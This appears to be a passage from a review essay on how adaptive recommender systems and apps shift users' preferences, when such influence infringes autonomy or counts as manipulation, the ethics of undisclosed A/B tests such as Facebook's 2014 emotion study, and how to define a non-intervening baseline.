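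In their own exercise app, Ontañón and Zhu tried to get round this by predicting how much a person would walk after seeing each kind of profile, without modelling whether the person preferred comparisons with more active or less active people. They also left out competition and goals. These features motivate exercise, but they would have pushed people towards comparing themselves with more active users, which was one of the tendencies the researchers wanted to measure. Leaving them out probably made the app less effective. Ontañón and Zhu suggest that an app could stay neutral while it learns about the user and then switch on its motivating features, but they acknowledge that what it had learned might no longer hold once those features were on.

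Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe a moving target mathematically. They represent a user's preferences as a vector p, a list of numbers for how much she likes features such as genres or themes, and an item as a similar vector q. Both have length 1. The user's affinity for the item is the product p·q, which runs from −1 (strong dislike) to 1 (a perfect match). Each time the system shows her the item, her preferences change according to the rule

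new preference ∝ p + η(p·q)q

The symbol ∝ means the result is then rescaled to length 1, and η is a positive number that measures how impressionable she is. Her preferences move towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes, a pattern called biased assimilation.

Take a user with an affinity of 0.5 for science fiction, and let η be 0.1. One showing adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 times q to her preferences, and after rescaling her affinity is about 0.54. For repeated showings of the same item, Dean and Morgenstern's proof gives a formula for her affinity aₜ after t showings:

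1/aₜ² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) × (1/a₀² − 1)

With a₀ = 0.5, the last bracket is 3. After ten showings the right-hand side is 3 × 1.1^(−20), or about 0.446, so a₁₀ = 1/√1.446, which is about 0.83. A system that assumed her tastes were fixed would treat her improving responses as evidence of how much she had liked science fiction all along.

The rule can also turn a trivial difference between people into a large one. Two users who start almost indifferent to science fiction, with affinities of 0.05 and −0.05, end up at about 0.99 and −0.99 after fifty showings. A system that showed them science fiction only to measure whether they liked it would have created most of the difference it measured. Dean and Morgenstern also give conditions under which a system can still infer someone's initial preferences while its recommendations are changing them.

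This is a model and not a measurement. Dean and Morgenstern took the rule from theoretical work on polarisation and didn't estimate it from the behaviour of real viewers, and the value of 0.1 for η is only an illustration. They note that people also get bored with very similar content, which would make affinity fall with repetition. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, assume instead that something keeps pulling people back to their original opinion. Leaving aside the influence of friends, which their model includes, a user's opinion after each item she consumes is

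α × original opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × the item's position

Suppose her original opinion is 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, the system keeps recommending items at 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.3. Her opinion then rises to about 0.64 and stays there, however many items she consumes. If she stops, it returns to within 0.01 of 0.5 in three steps. Under biased assimilation, she would keep moving towards the item, and nothing would bring her back when the system stopped showing it. The two models predict very different amounts of harm that a few weeks of exploration could do, and only long-term measurements of real users can decide between them.

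### How large and lasting the effects are

The larger effects above come mostly from experiments in which researchers deliberately misled people and measured the result almost immediately. False predictions moved ratings by 0.5 to 0.7 on the standardised scale, two or three times the larger estimate for the effect of asking questions. But a star rating given straight after an episode is much easier to change than how much someone exercises over the next two months, so this comparison may exaggerate the power of anchoring in everyday life. The half-point change in political attitudes was also measured in a survey taken after the writing task, so it doesn't show that the new opinions lasted.

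Asking people questions has the best evidence of lasting effects, although the average effect is small and disputed. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites a study in which people who answered questions about their drinking drank 18% less a year later. Striking results are more likely to be published and cited, so this one is a poor guide to a typical question's effect. Among the recommender experiments, the sleep-reminder campaign has the longest follow-up, but the extra late-night use after eight weeks may have come from the recommender as well as the viewers.

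Users' reactions may limit some of these effects. Cosley and colleagues found that people could detect a system that manipulated its predictions. Joseph Konstan, a member of that team, said in Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* that a system that lies gains some influence in the short term but loses trust in the long term. The writing-assistant experiments suggest that this protection is limited, since people can't withdraw their trust over a bias they don't notice.

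Some ways of gathering data seem to have no effect on the user. *No evidence of reactivity in accelerometry‐based measurement of physical activity and sleep* (2025) reports two field experiments in which measuring people with a motion sensor didn't change how much they moved or slept. In the second, participants didn't know in advance what the researchers intended to measure. A walking app that silently counts steps therefore probably doesn't change how much its user walks. But *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (2026) points out that feedback on one's own behaviour is a known cause of change, and Prompt A gives such feedback by showing the user how many steps she took yesterday.

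Repeated questions may change the people who answer them, but the evidence is uncertain. In a preregistered study from 2024, *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, people who reported their feelings several times a day became clearer about what they felt, but their mood stayed the same. The gain in clarity didn't depend on how often the researchers prompted them, so the questions may not have caused it. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* concludes that researchers still have no adequate way to identify when repeated questions change people, and recommends preliminary studies where an effect is likely. If the developers of an app that asks daily questions ran such a study, they would be conducting another experiment on their users.

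## When influence on a user infringes autonomy

A friend who talks someone into taking up running changes what she wants and does, but few people would say he infringes her autonomy. So evidence that prompts, displayed ratings and questions change users doesn't alone show that anyone has wronged them. Philosophers have proposed several ways to distinguish influence that leaves a person in charge of her own aims from influence that doesn't. They mostly agree about threats and hypnosis, but not about the small, repeated and often unannounced influences of adaptive systems.

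### What autonomy requires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that whether a person's will is free depends on her desires about her own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to act on that craving. Frankfurt called this second kind of desire, about which desire to act on, a second-order volition. If she smokes anyway, she doesn't have the will she wants, so her will isn't free. Her will is free when she acts on the desire she wants to act on and the match is her own doing, not luck. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), likewise treated autonomy as a capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. By this standard, autoplay infringes a user's autonomy if it keeps her watching while she wishes she could stop, but a walking prompt doesn't if she wants to act on her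 wish to be fit rather than her wish to stay on the sofa.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are only more desires. If a person must endorse an ordinary desire for it to count as hers, she seems to need to endorse that endorsement too, and so on. Frankfurt answered that the series stops once she commits herself to a desire decisively, because no further question then remains open for her. This deals with the regress, but another worry matters more for adaptive systems. A feed that makes people scroll more might also make them content to be people who scroll, and they would then endorse the result. Dworkin required that people's reflection on their desires be free of manipulation and similar interference, so he needs a separate account of what counts as interference.

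John Christman looked instead at how a desire arose. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he argues that a desire is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on its history, and if nothing in that history has distorted her reflection. For the walking app, this means telling the user how its trials led her to enjoy early walks, and seeing whether she still regards the wish as her own. Critics object that nobody controls the history of her desires, which begins in an upbringing she didn't choose, but Christman requires only that she be able to accept the history once she knows it. Users of adaptive systems may struggle to learn that history, since few of them could find out which trials they have been in.

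Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), added conditions that concern a person's situation as well as her mind. She needs an adequate range of options and independence, meaning that others don't coerce or manipulate her. A prompt she can swipe away doesn't change her options, but a film service that shows her only science fiction narrows her range in practice, even though the full catalogue is still there. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that other people condition everyone's decisions, and that a person remains autonomous as long as she treats her own reasons as the ones that count. They cite Raz's remark that an autonomous person is only "part author" of his life.

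Feminist philosophers such as Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar have objected to theories in which people make up their minds alone. On their relational accounts, people acquire the capacity for autonomy from others and exercise it among them. Susser and colleagues, building on this work, point out that other people teach us to reflect and give us options, but also narrow our choices, as when girls hear that medicine isn't for women. On this view, judging an influence means looking at the whole relationship between the user and the company, and asking whether it strengthens her ability to judge for herself and lets her question what the company does. The usual objection is that if autonomy needs equal and supportive relationships, people living under oppression lack it, and others may feel entitled to decide for them. Susser and colleagues reply that people always exercise autonomy in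 social settings, but that those settings don't have to be equal.

### Hidden influence and careless influence

Raz and Dworkin both need an account of manipulation, and the literature on digital technology offers two main competing ones. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. A persuader openly offers reasons or incentives, and a coercer removes every acceptable option but one. In both cases the target knows what is happening and makes her own decision. A manipulator influences her without her awareness, or undermines assumptions she normally relies on so that she can't easily notice the influence.

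Susser and colleagues give examples involving someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her, they tempt her but don't manipulate her, because she can see what they are doing. If other friends know that she worries about her weight and post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, they do manipulate her, even though she ends up doing what she thinks best. For Susser and colleagues, manipulation strictly requires only that the influence be intentionally concealed. Manipulators usually also exploit a weakness, and the practice is more worrying the more closely they target one person's weaknesses.

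Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who helped to popularise nudges, doubts that anyone can specify what has to be disclosed. Susser and colleagues think a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets need not explain the psychology that makes them work, because people roughly understand why the warnings are there. If it emerged that alcohol companies had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would turn to drink, people would have been wrong about the warnings' purpose and would rightly feel manipulated. By the same standard, a walking app need not explain its algorithm, but its users must be right about what it is steering them towards.

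Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is often quite open. In a case he takes from Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, a marketing expert starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how and why they reached her, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Susser and colleagues discuss similar cases and deny that they are manipulation. They count it as coercion if the target can't resist, and as persuasion by bad reasons if she can resist but doesn't. This keeps their definition simple, but it means saying that a person who can't resist a drink has been coerced, which stretches the meaning of the word considerably.

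Klenk also objects that if seeing through a trick means there was no manipulation, then whether a car salesman manipulates depends on how alert his customer is. Policy might then shift towards educating the public instead of restraining firms. This is a fair objection to the definition of successful manipulation, but it has less force against the manipulative practices that Susser and colleagues propose to police. They judge these practices by whether the influencer tried to conceal, exploit and target, whatever the result.

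Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. Someone manipulates a person if he tries to get her to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether his method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so. By this definition, an app's notification is manipulative if the designers would still have chosen it had it shown users no reason to act. (Klenk's discussion of the meditation app Headspace reverses this test, which must be a slip, since it contradicts his definition.) The obvious objection is that the definition covers far too much, including ordinary selling and most of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts that it is broad, but replies that manipulation isn't by definition wrong, so calling something manipulative leaves open whether it is wrong. The label is therefore a weaker criticism when he uses it than when Susser and colleagues do, since they hold that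 manipulation always does some harm, even where it is justified.

### Four cases

These accounts are easier to compare when applied to particular interventions.

- **Random prompt.** The walking app has told its user that it varies its messages to learn what works. This morning it picks A or B at random.
- **Undisclosed A/B test.** A video service gives half of its viewers a new ranking without telling anyone, and will keep whichever ranking makes people watch longer.
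- **Direct question.** The walking app asks its user on Sunday how many days she plans to walk next week.
- **Trial timed to weakness.** The app infers when she is feeling low, and secretly tests whether she is more likely to buy paid coaching at those moments.

| Account | Random prompt | Undisclosed A/B test | Direct question | Trial timed to weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Acceptable if she wants to be moved to walk | Acceptable unless she wishes she could stop watching | Acceptable | Infringes autonomy if she doesn't want low moods to drive her spending |
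| History | Acceptable | Depends on how she would react if she knew | Acceptable | Probably infringes autonomy |
| Options and independence | Acceptable | Her options remain, but her independence is in doubt | Acceptable | Infringes her independence |
| Relational | Acceptable if she doesn't come to depend on prompts | Doubtful, because viewers can't question it | Acceptable, and may help her reflect | Infringes autonomy |
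| Hidden influence | Not manipulative | Manipulative if it works in a way viewers wouldn't expect | Manipulative only if it conceals its purpose | Manipulative |
| Careless influence | Depends on how the designers chose the messages | Manipulative | Depends on why the designers ask | Manipulative |

The timed trial is objectionable on every account, but for different reasons, and small changes to the case would make the accounts disagree again. If the app announced that it sends offers when users seem low, the influence would no longer be hidden. Susser and colleagues would then need a different objection, while Klenk would still consider the influence manipulative. If instead the user had come to like cheering herself up by spending money, Frankfurt's test would give no grounds for objection, but Christman's might, depending on how she came to like it.

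Susser and colleagues discuss similar real practices. Uber has sent drivers who were about to log off messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330". Susser and colleagues judge that these messages are not manipulative, because the pressure is open and not significantly targeted, but say it would be a worry if Uber secretly sent them when drivers' bills were coming due. They also discuss a leaked Facebook document from 2017, which reportedly described how advertisers could reach teenagers at moments when the teenagers felt worthless or insecure. In their view, that practice was undoubtedly manipulative if it took place, which Facebook denied.

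However, timing an influence to a moment of weakness doesn't in itself infringe autonomy. A stop-smoking app does this when it sends encouragement during cravings. If its user knows about the timing and wants it, the app is helping her act on the desire she wants to act on.

The rival accounts of manipulation imply different remedies for the undisclosed A/B test. Telling viewers about the test would mostly satisfy Susser and colleagues, but it would do nothing to satisfy Klenk, because the service would still choose whichever ranking kept people watching longest, whether or not they had any reason to continue.

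Klenk's account also raises a concern about the random prompt, which looks harmless on every other view. A bandit that maximises step counts compares averages, which don't show whether a message gave the user a reason to walk or made her feel guilty. Klenk suggested in 2021 that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most machines couldn't grasp causes, let alone reasons. That argument is much less convincing for today's language models, but it still applies to a simple bandit. The responsibility then falls on whoever writes the messages. It matters little which message the bandit picks if each one gives the user a real reason to walk, but if some work by guilt or false urgency, the bandit will send those whenever they raise the step count.

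The direct question can be manipulative too if it is a prompt disguised as a survey. Asking people whether they intend to exercise may make them exercise slightly more, and designers could ask for that reason alone. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case in Minnesota, where the state told residents that 90% of them paid their taxes. Although the statement was true, Susser and colleagues consider the tactic plausibly manipulative if the state concealed its purpose. The app could avoid the problem by telling its user that many people find it useful to state a plan.

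### Consent and the Facebook emotion study

The best-known dispute over an undisclosed test concerns a study of Facebook users that Adam Kramer and colleagues published in 2014. They reduced the emotional content in the News Feeds of 689,003 people, the figure Kanwal and Tran give. According to a passage quoted in *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet*, people who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive and more negative posts, and the reverse happened when they saw fewer negative ones. Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions can spread through a social network without in-person contact.

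Facebook didn't ask these users whether they wanted to take part. *Laying the groundwork*, which uses the case in teaching, explains that the researchers presumed consent from the site's terms of use. It divides informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The terms of use do poorly on all three. A general clause doesn't tell users that someone will alter the mood of their feed, so they have nothing specific to understand. They couldn't refuse a particular experiment they didn't know about, and could refuse in general only by leaving the site and losing touch with people there.

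*Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* doubts that users had given informed consent or could opt out, and says the study manipulated and harmed them. The charge of manipulation holds up on either account, because the researchers concealed what they were doing and chose a method that gave users no reason to write more or less cheerfully. The charge of harm is weaker, because the study measured the words people posted and not how they felt. But if Susser and colleagues are right, interfering with someone's decisions can infringe her autonomy even when she would have acted the same way without the interference. They quote T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better.

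The Facebook study was unusual mainly because its results were published. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that users in A/B tests on social media are never asked for consent and rarely know about the test. It considers the risk usually minimal, since most tests compare versions of a message, but advises researchers to take more care with sensitive topics or deceptive methods. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* lists the Facebook study as an example of missing consent, but acknowledges that such experiments can also help expose the power platforms have over their users.

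### Whether imposing a policy is more respectful than testing it

Facebook had to show its users posts in some order, and nobody had consented to the usual order either. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, extend this point into a general defence of testing. If a company may give everyone either A or B without asking, then giving A to half and B to half exposes nobody to anything unacceptable. They argue that the test is no different, with respect to autonomy, from imposing either policy on everyone.

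Many people nevertheless dislike an experiment comparing two policies more than either policy applied to everyone. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer and colleagues asked people to rate decisions by a fictional manager or doctor. In one study, a hospital director wanted to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. On a scale where 5 means very appropriate, participants gave an average of 3.93 to printing the precautions on doctors' badges and 4.35 to hanging them on posters, but only 2.74 to an experiment comparing the two. In the four studies where the researchers analysed written comments, 18% of those who judged an experiment complained that nobody had been told or asked. Fewer than 1% of those who judged a policy for everyone made this complaint, although none of the descriptions mentioned consent.

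Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a less puzzling explanation. Suppose 30% of guests can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each objectionable to 30%, but an experiment that hands out both at random is objectionable to 60%, even if none of them object to experiments as such. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore compared ratings of the experiment with an estimate of how each person would have rated the policy they liked least. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the experiment averaged 3.48 and the least-liked policy 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They thought the other two scenarios, both medical, had design flaws. For instance, only the experiment showed the hospital director withholding one of two life-saving measures for no stated reason.

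The estimate was necessary because each participant had rated only one decision. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then had 1,955 people rate A, B and the experiment together. In every scenario except the one about self-driving car design, four of the five, the experiment scored lower on average than people's own least-liked policy. About 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, while 37% ranked the experiment as the best of the three choices. A team led by Mazar later called the aversion "neither generalizable nor robust", and Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the team's own direct replication had reproduced it. The aversion is probably real in some settings, but it is a minority reaction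 and depends on how researchers describe the choice.

These surveys can't settle whether the objectors are right. Meyer and colleagues argue convincingly that it is inconsistent to ask for consent only when a company tests something, and that companies have an incentive to avoid the criticism by not testing. They give the example of Pearson Education, which drew protests for randomly varying whether its software encouraged students. The students who got no encouragement attempted more problems, so a company that trusted its instincts might have given everyone the worse version. In the lecture slides *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer (2019) argues that organisations with captive audiences, such as businesses and schools, often have an ethical obligation to experiment.

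However, the argument shows only that testing a practice is no worse than imposing it, and imposing it may itself be disrespectful. One can consistently require consent for both or for neither. The argument also applies less well to adaptive systems than to a hospital's posters.

Meyer and colleagues defend comparisons in which neither option is known to be worse. A bandit meets this condition at first but gradually stops meeting it. Once the walking app has good evidence that A suits its user, every further trial of B gives her the option that is probably worse for her. There is still a reason to test B, since she may have changed, but the test no longer meets Meyer and colleagues' condition.

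A personalised test also produces knowledge about a particular person. The hospital's test shows whether posters work, but the app's timed trial shows when this user is easiest to sell to, and the app can then use that against her. When a policy applies to everyone, people can see it, discuss it and complain about it together, but a user who has her own version may not know there is anything to complain about.

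### How personalisation supports autonomy

Refusing to personalise can harm users' autonomy, just as personalising can. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes this case for conversational assistants. Companies usually train an assistant on many people's ratings, combined into a single standard. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, the assistant learns to be direct with everyone. A user who is also in the minority on formality and level of detail gets answers that suit them poorly in all three respects. Because the raters are disproportionately Western and educated, Gârbacea argues that a common standard would impose the dominant values, while personalisation respects people's freedom to define their own.

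Personalisation also saves effort. Without it, a user has to keep telling an assistant how she wants it to behave, or search through thousands of titles on a film service. A film that a viewer will never find adds little to the range of options Raz had in mind, and a list of the most popular films is least helpful to people with unusual tastes. A good recommendation can show a viewer a film she would have wanted to watch but didn't know existed. This adds to her options and leaves the choice to her.

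Gârbacea also cites a benchmark of personalised tasks on which personalised language models outperformed ordinary ones by 15 to 30%. These performance gains support a claim about autonomy only so far as users would want the tasks done that way. She acknowledges the danger that a system that satisfies users' present preferences too smoothly may remove the occasions on which they would have questioned them. Autonomy includes the ability to revise one's preferences as well as to have them met, so it matters which part of the work a system takes over. A service that suggests ten well-chosen films saves a viewer time and still lets her decide what to watch, but a service that starts the next film automatically also makes that decision for her.

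Gârbacea responds to the worry that detailed user models make manipulation easier by arguing that a system built for the majority also manipulates people, making them more alike. That isn't manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it, since a common default needn't conceal anything and doesn't target anyone. Her better point is that refusing to personalise doesn't remove influence, and Kanwal and Tran similarly hold that no design is neutral. This supports personalising openly, but not running secret trials. For example, an assistant can learn that a user likes short answers because she says so, and can tell her it has learned this. Gârbacea would adapt tone and format freely, require safeguards for topics that involve values, and keep factual accuracy the same for everyone.

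### Whether benefits can justify influence without permission

A designer might accept all this and still argue that users end up better off. Susser and colleagues allow that good results can sometimes justify manipulation, for example to rescue a kidnapping victim, but they insist that its harm must still be weighed. Klenk suspects that careless influence is often permissible, as with parents and young children. Neither example is much like an adult using an app, who faces no emergency and can consider reasons if someone gives them to her.

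A more promising argument appeals to what she will think later. Someone who finds the walking prompts irritating in January may be glad of them by June. Kanwal and Tran write a condition of this kind into their model of how systems ought to treat changing preferences. A system's policy is acceptable only if

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

τ is the whole course of events, including what the system did, and θ_T is the set of preferences the person has at the end. D measures how dissatisfied she would be when she looks back with those preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. The condition rules out a policy that pleases people now and leaves them with regrets. But meeting the condition isn't enough to justify a policy, because the system has helped to shape θ_T. The feed that makes people content to scroll would meet it. The condition therefore needs the other limits that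 Kanwal and Tran combine it with, including limits on manipulation.

Trials raise a further difficulty because designers run them when they don't yet know whether B will help the user. The sleep reminders on the Chinese video platform, for example, had the opposite of their intended effect. Designers can promise beforehand only that a trial will be informative, and much of that value may go to other people when a system pools its data, as PEARL's did. Medical researchers normally have to get a person's consent before using them to learn something for the benefit of others.

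Asking users is also often easy, which weakens the appeal to benefits more than any other consideration does. If a user would agree to the trials, the company can ask her and get the same benefit with her permission. If she would refuse, she doesn't think the benefit is worth it, and she may reasonably prefer to choose for herself, as Scanlon does with his furniture. PEARL shows that researchers can run a large bandit trial on people who know they are in a study, although volunteers may respond better to prompts than other users would.

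Telling a user exactly what a trial measures may change how she responds, and asking permission before every change of wording would annoy people more than the changes do. In such cases, a company has a reasonable argument for relying on broad permission given in advance, as long as the user would accept both options, little is at stake for her, and the trial serves an aim she already has. Testing two honest prompts in a walking app meets these conditions, but testing when a user is sad enough to buy coaching does not, and the only real reason for not asking her is that she would say no.

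## What counts as not intervening

Claiming that a walking app changed its user, or that a trial made her worse off, means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The obvious comparison is with the app leaving her alone. A non-intervening baseline is a reference policy meant to represent that case. Researchers have proposed several, which differ partly because "leaving her alone" can mean at least three things.

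### Not adapting, not experimenting and not shifting preferences

The app could avoid adapting by sending everyone prompt A every morning. It could adapt but never experiment on purpose, by always sending the prompt with the better record. Or it could adapt without shifting her preferences, for example by learning that she walks at lunchtime and moving its reminders to noon.

A system can satisfy one of these meanings and fail another, though people often confuse them. A year of prompt A involves no adaptation or experiments, but it might still turn her into a keen walker. A system that adapts without experimenting can change her even more. Dean and Morgenstern model tastes that move towards items a person already likes. They prove that if a film service finds one item a viewer mildly likes and shows it repeatedly, its total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, because her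 taste moves to match the item. The service has then stopped experimenting and its ratings are excellent, but it has replaced most of her original preferences.

Keeping a user's preferences stable takes more adaptation. Suppose a viewer likes science fiction and documentaries equally, with an affinity of 0.71 for each, and her impressionability, η, is 0.1. One science-fiction film moves her affinities to 0.74 and 0.67, and one documentary then moves both back to 0.71. Alternating works here because the two genres have nothing in common. Real items overlap, so Dean and Morgenstern's algorithm works out a separate mix for each user in which the items' effects on her preferences roughly cancel. The algorithm needs her initial preferences, and if it has to learn them from her reactions to films, showing her those films also changes them. A system designed to avoid shifting preferences may therefore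 have to collect more detailed data about its users than one designed without that aim.

### Influence as a difference from inaction

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn the idea of leaving someone alone into a definition of influence. They write θₜ for a person's cognitive state at time t, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Over H steps she passes through a sequence of states, ξ = (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1}). Chance plays a part in this, so each policy π gives every possible sequence some probability. One special policy, π_noop, always takes a do-nothing action, and the probabilities under it describe how she would have developed naturally. A policy π influences her if

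P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop)

Suppose a user has a 30% chance of coming to enjoy walking by the summer without prompts, and a 50% chance with them. The prompts influence her by this definition, although nobody could tell from her case alone whether she would have come to enjoy walking anyway.

The definition is deliberately broad. It includes influence that people want, such as the effect of a good teaching program, and influence that nobody intended. Any difference counts, however small, so almost every policy that does something meets the definition. The definition also leaves open whether anyone has done wrong. If an app tries to exploit a user's low moods and fails, it has not influenced her in this sense, but the attempt would still be wrong under most of the accounts of autonomy and manipulation discussed earlier.

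Carroll and colleagues' analysis depends on what π_noop, the do-nothing policy, is. They assume that such a policy exists but acknowledge that it is hard to pin down in practice. They advise more caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

### No system and no action

The simplest baseline is a world without the system, which researchers approximate by paying people to stop using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 experiment which found that leaving Facebook reduced people's political polarisation. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports an experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that compared two ways of not intervening. For four weeks, one group switched personalisation off and another stopped using the app. The group without personalisation used Douyin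 less afterwards and reported working or studying more efficiently. The group that stopped using the app returned to its old level of use, and its mental health got worse.

A month without an app is a poor baseline for how someone would have lived if the app had never existed. She may lose touch with friends who are still on it, and she fills the time with something else, perhaps another feed. She also keeps whatever tastes the app has already given her.

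People's views would change even without recommenders. *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012) models a single person in an environment that never changes. If she is strongly biased towards evidence that fits her views, she drifts to one extreme or the other, depending on which side of a threshold she started. If her bias is weak, she drifts to the threshold itself. People also change each other's views. Alidou, Baligács and Hazła (2025), in *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*, studied people whose opinions move closer when they broadly agree and further apart when they broadly disagree. They proved that such a population splits into two opposite camps, however many topics people have opinions on. If a recommender's users become polarised, the recommender hasn't necessarily influenced them, since they might have polarised without it.

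A do-nothing action is a more modest baseline because the system stays in place. It is easy to define for the walking app, which can send no prompt. But a film service has to put something on its home page, and a blank page would be a strange design with effects of its own.

An assistant can favour one of a user's conflicting preferences over another by doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. If the assistant does nothing, no food arrives, and it has enforced her old preference over her new one.

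### Preferences frozen at the start

Another option is to compare a user's current preferences with those she had when she joined. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use this as one of two baselines in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, and call it "very crude" because it treats every change as a possible problem. People change for many reasons unrelated to software. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, that older people care more about close relationships and emotional stability, and that hunger makes people more impatient. A music service that measured someone's taste at 15 and again at 25 would find a large shift, but most of it might be due to growing up.

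The starting point is also arbitrary. A viewer who joins a new video service may have spent years on another one, so freezing her preferences on the first day would preserve the older service's influence.

Using frozen preferences to measure a system's influence only exaggerates that influence, but making them the system's target can lead it to intervene more. In another of Carroll and colleagues' 2024 examples, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who then wants to see more conspiracy content. Suppose the system records his preferences then, and he later starts to lose interest by himself. A system that serves the recorded preferences will try to draw him back in. Measuring his preferences again every few months might not help, because once he is back he may say that he wants to stay.

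### Random content

Carroll and colleagues' other baseline in 2022 was a recommender that picks content at random. Their ideal baseline was a user who could see everything available, not just a small, biased selection, and decide for herself how her tastes should develop. Nobody can collect data from such a user, so they settled for random recommendations, which at least remove the influence of a policy pursuing some goal.

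Random choice does not remove the influence of the catalogue. If four fifths of a film service's titles are thrillers, a random page is mostly thrillers, and whoever bought the titles has decided what viewers become familiar with. In the team's own simulation, random content also shifted users' preferences, in the opposite direction from recommenders trained for engagement.

A mathematical result suggests that random content can even divide a population. *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (Hązła, Jin and colleagues, 2019), the source of the updating rule in Dean and Morgenstern's model, uses vectors to represent people's opinions on several topics. At each step, everyone receives the same message, a vector with a completely random direction. Hązła and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any two people end up in either complete agreement or complete opposition. If opinions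 are evenly spread at the start, the population splits into two camps of about equal size.

The proof follows the angle between two people's vectors, which is 0° if they agree completely and 180° if they are opposed.

1. A random message leaves this angle unchanged on average. It is as likely to bring two people together as to drive them apart, once the sizes of the movements are taken into account.
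2. Unless the two people are already almost identical or almost opposite, each message has a real chance of changing the angle noticeably.
3. A quantity that stays within limits and has no average drift must eventually settle down. Because of the second fact, it can settle only at 0° or 180°.

Since the average angle between two people stays constant, the chance that they end up opposed is their starting angle divided by 180°. Two people who begin in fair agreement, at 60°, have a one in three chance of ending up completely opposed, even though nobody chose any message to divide them.

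This result depends on the model's assumptions. Everyone has to receive the same message at the same time, as with a newspaper's front page. A random recommender usually draws separately for each user, which the theorem doesn't cover, although each user's preferences would still wander because nothing in the rule pulls them back. The rule also gives a message and its exact opposite the same effect, and Hązła and colleagues acknowledge that their model conflicts with some evidence that hearing the other side reduces polarisation. *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics* (2021) proves that many variants of the model lead to the same complete split, but also gives one in which only a weaker kind of polarisation occurs. If people are instead anchored to their original opinions, as Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume, a run of random messages should do little lasting harm. The theorem therefore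 shows that a policy with no aim and no knowledge of its users can still move them a long way, but it doesn't show that random feeds polarise real people.

### Popular and chronological order

Platforms can't easily offer a random feed, because most people would hate it, but they do offer feeds ordered by popularity or date. In August 2023 TikTok announced an unpersonalised feed for users in the EU, made up of videos popular in their area and videos from accounts they follow (Tubefilter, 2023). A popularity list depends on what other people watched, which the personalised recommender helped to determine. The list also shows many people the same things at once, which is close to the situation in Hązła and colleagues' theorem.

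A chronological feed shows the latest posts from the accounts a user follows. It has become the usual baseline for studying social media because it seems to reflect only the user's own choices. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) uses this baseline to audit Twitter's ranking algorithm. For each of 806 users in February 2023, it compares the ten tweets the algorithm would have shown first with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The ranked tweets were more emotional and more hostile to political opponents.

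The comparison with the baseline controls for whom people follow, but Milli and colleagues explain that it can't show why the two sets of tweets differ. A user may follow someone who writes both angry and calm tweets and prefer the angry ones, but have no way to ask for them. The ranking would then be giving her what she wants. Milli and colleagues therefore asked people about each tweet, and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked.

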